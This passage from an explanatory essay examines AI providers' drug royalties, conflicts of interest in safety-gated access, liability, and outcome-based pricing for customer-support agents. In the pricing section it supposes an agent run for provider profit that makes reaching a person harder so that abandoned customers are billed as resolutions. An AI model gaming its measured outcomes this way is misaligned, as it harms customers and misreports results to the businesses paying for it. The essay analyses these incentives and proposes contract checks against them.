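A provider that takes royalties would act as a gatekeeper by choosing which customers get its best models. Anthropic already restricts access for safety reasons, because a model that can design medicines may also help someone design a weapon. 龙 describes a verification program that gives trusted life-science organizations Anthropic's strongest models with looser safeguards. The research firm Sacra says that Mythos 5.1, available only through trusted programs, uses the same underlying model as the more widely available Fable 5.1.

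There is no public evidence that Anthropic favors customers who pay it more. But if a provider earned a 2% royalty on one company's drug and nothing on a rival's, it could profit from a slow safety review of the rival. The rival would find the review hard to challenge, since the provider could not safely publish every reason for refusing access to a dangerous capability. The people who approve access should therefore not know which applicants have royalty deals, and refused applicants should be able to appeal to someone outside the sales team.

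The conflict is sharper when the provider makes drugs itself, because it may then compete with its customers. Sanofi, Novo Nordisk and AbbVie use Claude, according to BioSpace. In 2026 Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, for a reported $400 million, and then Mithril Medicine, a one-person company working on two rare childhood muscular dystrophies. Anthropic hopes to be ready for human trials of a Mithril treatment as early as the end of 2028. OpenAI has moved less far in this direction. *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio* (Mills, 2026) describes a startup whose AI agents help drug companies manage development. OpenAI is therefore buying tools for its customers rather than drugs that would compete with theirs.

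Anthropic gives a reasonable explanation in *Anthropic's Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (Udinmwen, 2026), which is that the best way to find and fix bottlenecks is to "get deeply involved in real drug programs". Anthropic also plans to work on neglected diseases that other companies consider unprofitable, which reduces the overlap with its customers. A company that relied on royalties would have little reason to choose those diseases.

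The overlap could grow, though. A customer's questions may reveal which protein it is studying and which approaches have failed, which would be valuable to a provider with a competing drug program. Amazon was accused of using its sellers' private data in its own retail business, and in 2022 it promised the European Commission that it wouldn't. An assistant provider could make a similar promise and keep its drug researchers away from customers' conversations. A 2% royalty would give the provider some stake in the customer's success, but a much smaller one than it would have in a rival drug it owned.

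### Who answers for the drug

A provider's responsibility for a harmful drug should depend mostly on its control over the drug. If it supplies a model and collects 2%, the drug company still chooses the molecule, runs the trials and answers to regulators. Trials can also catch a model's mistake before the drug goes on sale, a protection that users of a diet app don't have. A provider whose scientists helped choose the molecule would be easier to hold liable, as with the lease-drafting software. Anthropic would itself be the developer of a Mithril treatment, even without a royalty.

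It is less clear who is in control when a model does the checking. The drug developer Enveda tested Claude on 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents. According to 龙, Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and 7 they had missed, and cut their time from more than 25 hours to less than 3. Enveda is probably safer with Claude than without it. But if its staff come to rely on Claude and it misses a contaminated batch, Enveda may argue that the provider should share the blame. The contract should settle this in advance, and if the provider takes a royalty, Enveda has a fair argument for asking it to accept some of the risk.

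### Paying only when the AI works

Outcome-based pricing is further along than royalties. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had begun letting some major customers pay this way for tasks such as handling customer support requests. OpenAI hadn't announced it, and the customers, prices and terms are unknown, according to TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works*. The next month Friar confirmed that OpenAI was testing pricing based on business outcomes, as Hu (2026) reports in *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source*.

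OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, predicted in July that corporate technology teams would focus more on outcome-based pricing within 12 months (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes*). Taylor also runs Sierra, which sells customer service agents this way, so he has a commercial interest in its adoption. In a 2026 survey of companies building AI products, 23% used outcome-based pricing, up from 18% six months earlier (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*).

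Customer support adopted outcome-based pricing first because a resolved request is fairly easy to define. The software company Intercom charges 99 cents for each conversation its agent resolves. It initially expected each resolution to cost it $1.21, so it lost 22 cents on each one until its costs fell. Salesforce started by charging $2 per conversation whether or not the agent solved anything. It now also negotiates contracts based on how much its AI raises customers' sales or cuts their costs, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs*. Those contracts bring back the attribution problem, since sales may rise because of a marketing campaign or the time of year. The payments company Stripe therefore advises sellers to write explicit attribution rules.

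Even a request counted as resolved may not have helped the customer. Intercom has counted a conversation as resolved if the customer says the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help, and some customers who leave that way have given up.

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests, resolves 600 and passes 400 to human staff. At 99 cents per resolution, its provider earns $594. If the agent makes it harder to reach a person and 100 of the 400 customers give up, the provider can bill for 700 resolutions and earn $693. The business that bought the agent may not object. If its staff cost $6 per request, it saves $600 on those 100 requests and pays $99 more in fees, though it may later lose those customers.

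The fee can also make the provider give up too soon. If an attempt costs it 30 cents, it loses money on average on requests with less than about a 30% chance of success. The business saves $6 on each success, so an attempt benefits the two companies combined whenever the chance of success is above 5%. An agent run for the provider's profit would therefore answer password questions but pass along billing disputes, which it is less likely to resolve.

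Contracts can counter these incentives, though each term has a weakness:

| Term | What it discourages | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No fee if the customer returns with the same problem within a week | Closing requests too early | Misses people who never come back |
| Random checks by a person, with a penalty for each false resolution | Counting unsolved requests | Costs money, and reviewers may disagree |
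| A clear way to reach a person at any time | Wearing customers down | Some people will skip the agent entirely |
| Higher fees for harder requests | Avoiding difficult work | Disputes over which requests are hard |

The penalty matters because if the provider only lost its fee when caught, it would still profit from every false resolution that nobody catches. With a 99-cent fee and a $5 penalty, checking one resolution in six is just enough to make false resolutions unprofitable.

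Zendesk, another support software company, charges only for resolutions that an AI model confirms within 72 hours of the conversation. That is stricter than counting everyone who leaves as a resolution, but Zendesk both sells the resolutions and runs the test. The buyer should be able to have its own staff or an outside firm recheck a sample, since different AI graders can give quite different counts, as they did with the flight recommendations.

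Outcome-based pricing makes the provider pay for failed attempts, but usually not for the damage a wrong answer causes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. If the airline had been paying a provider 99 cents per resolution, getting that fee back would have covered very little of the compensation. A business that wants its provider to cover such losses has to negotiate that separately, which is easier for a large customer than for a small one.
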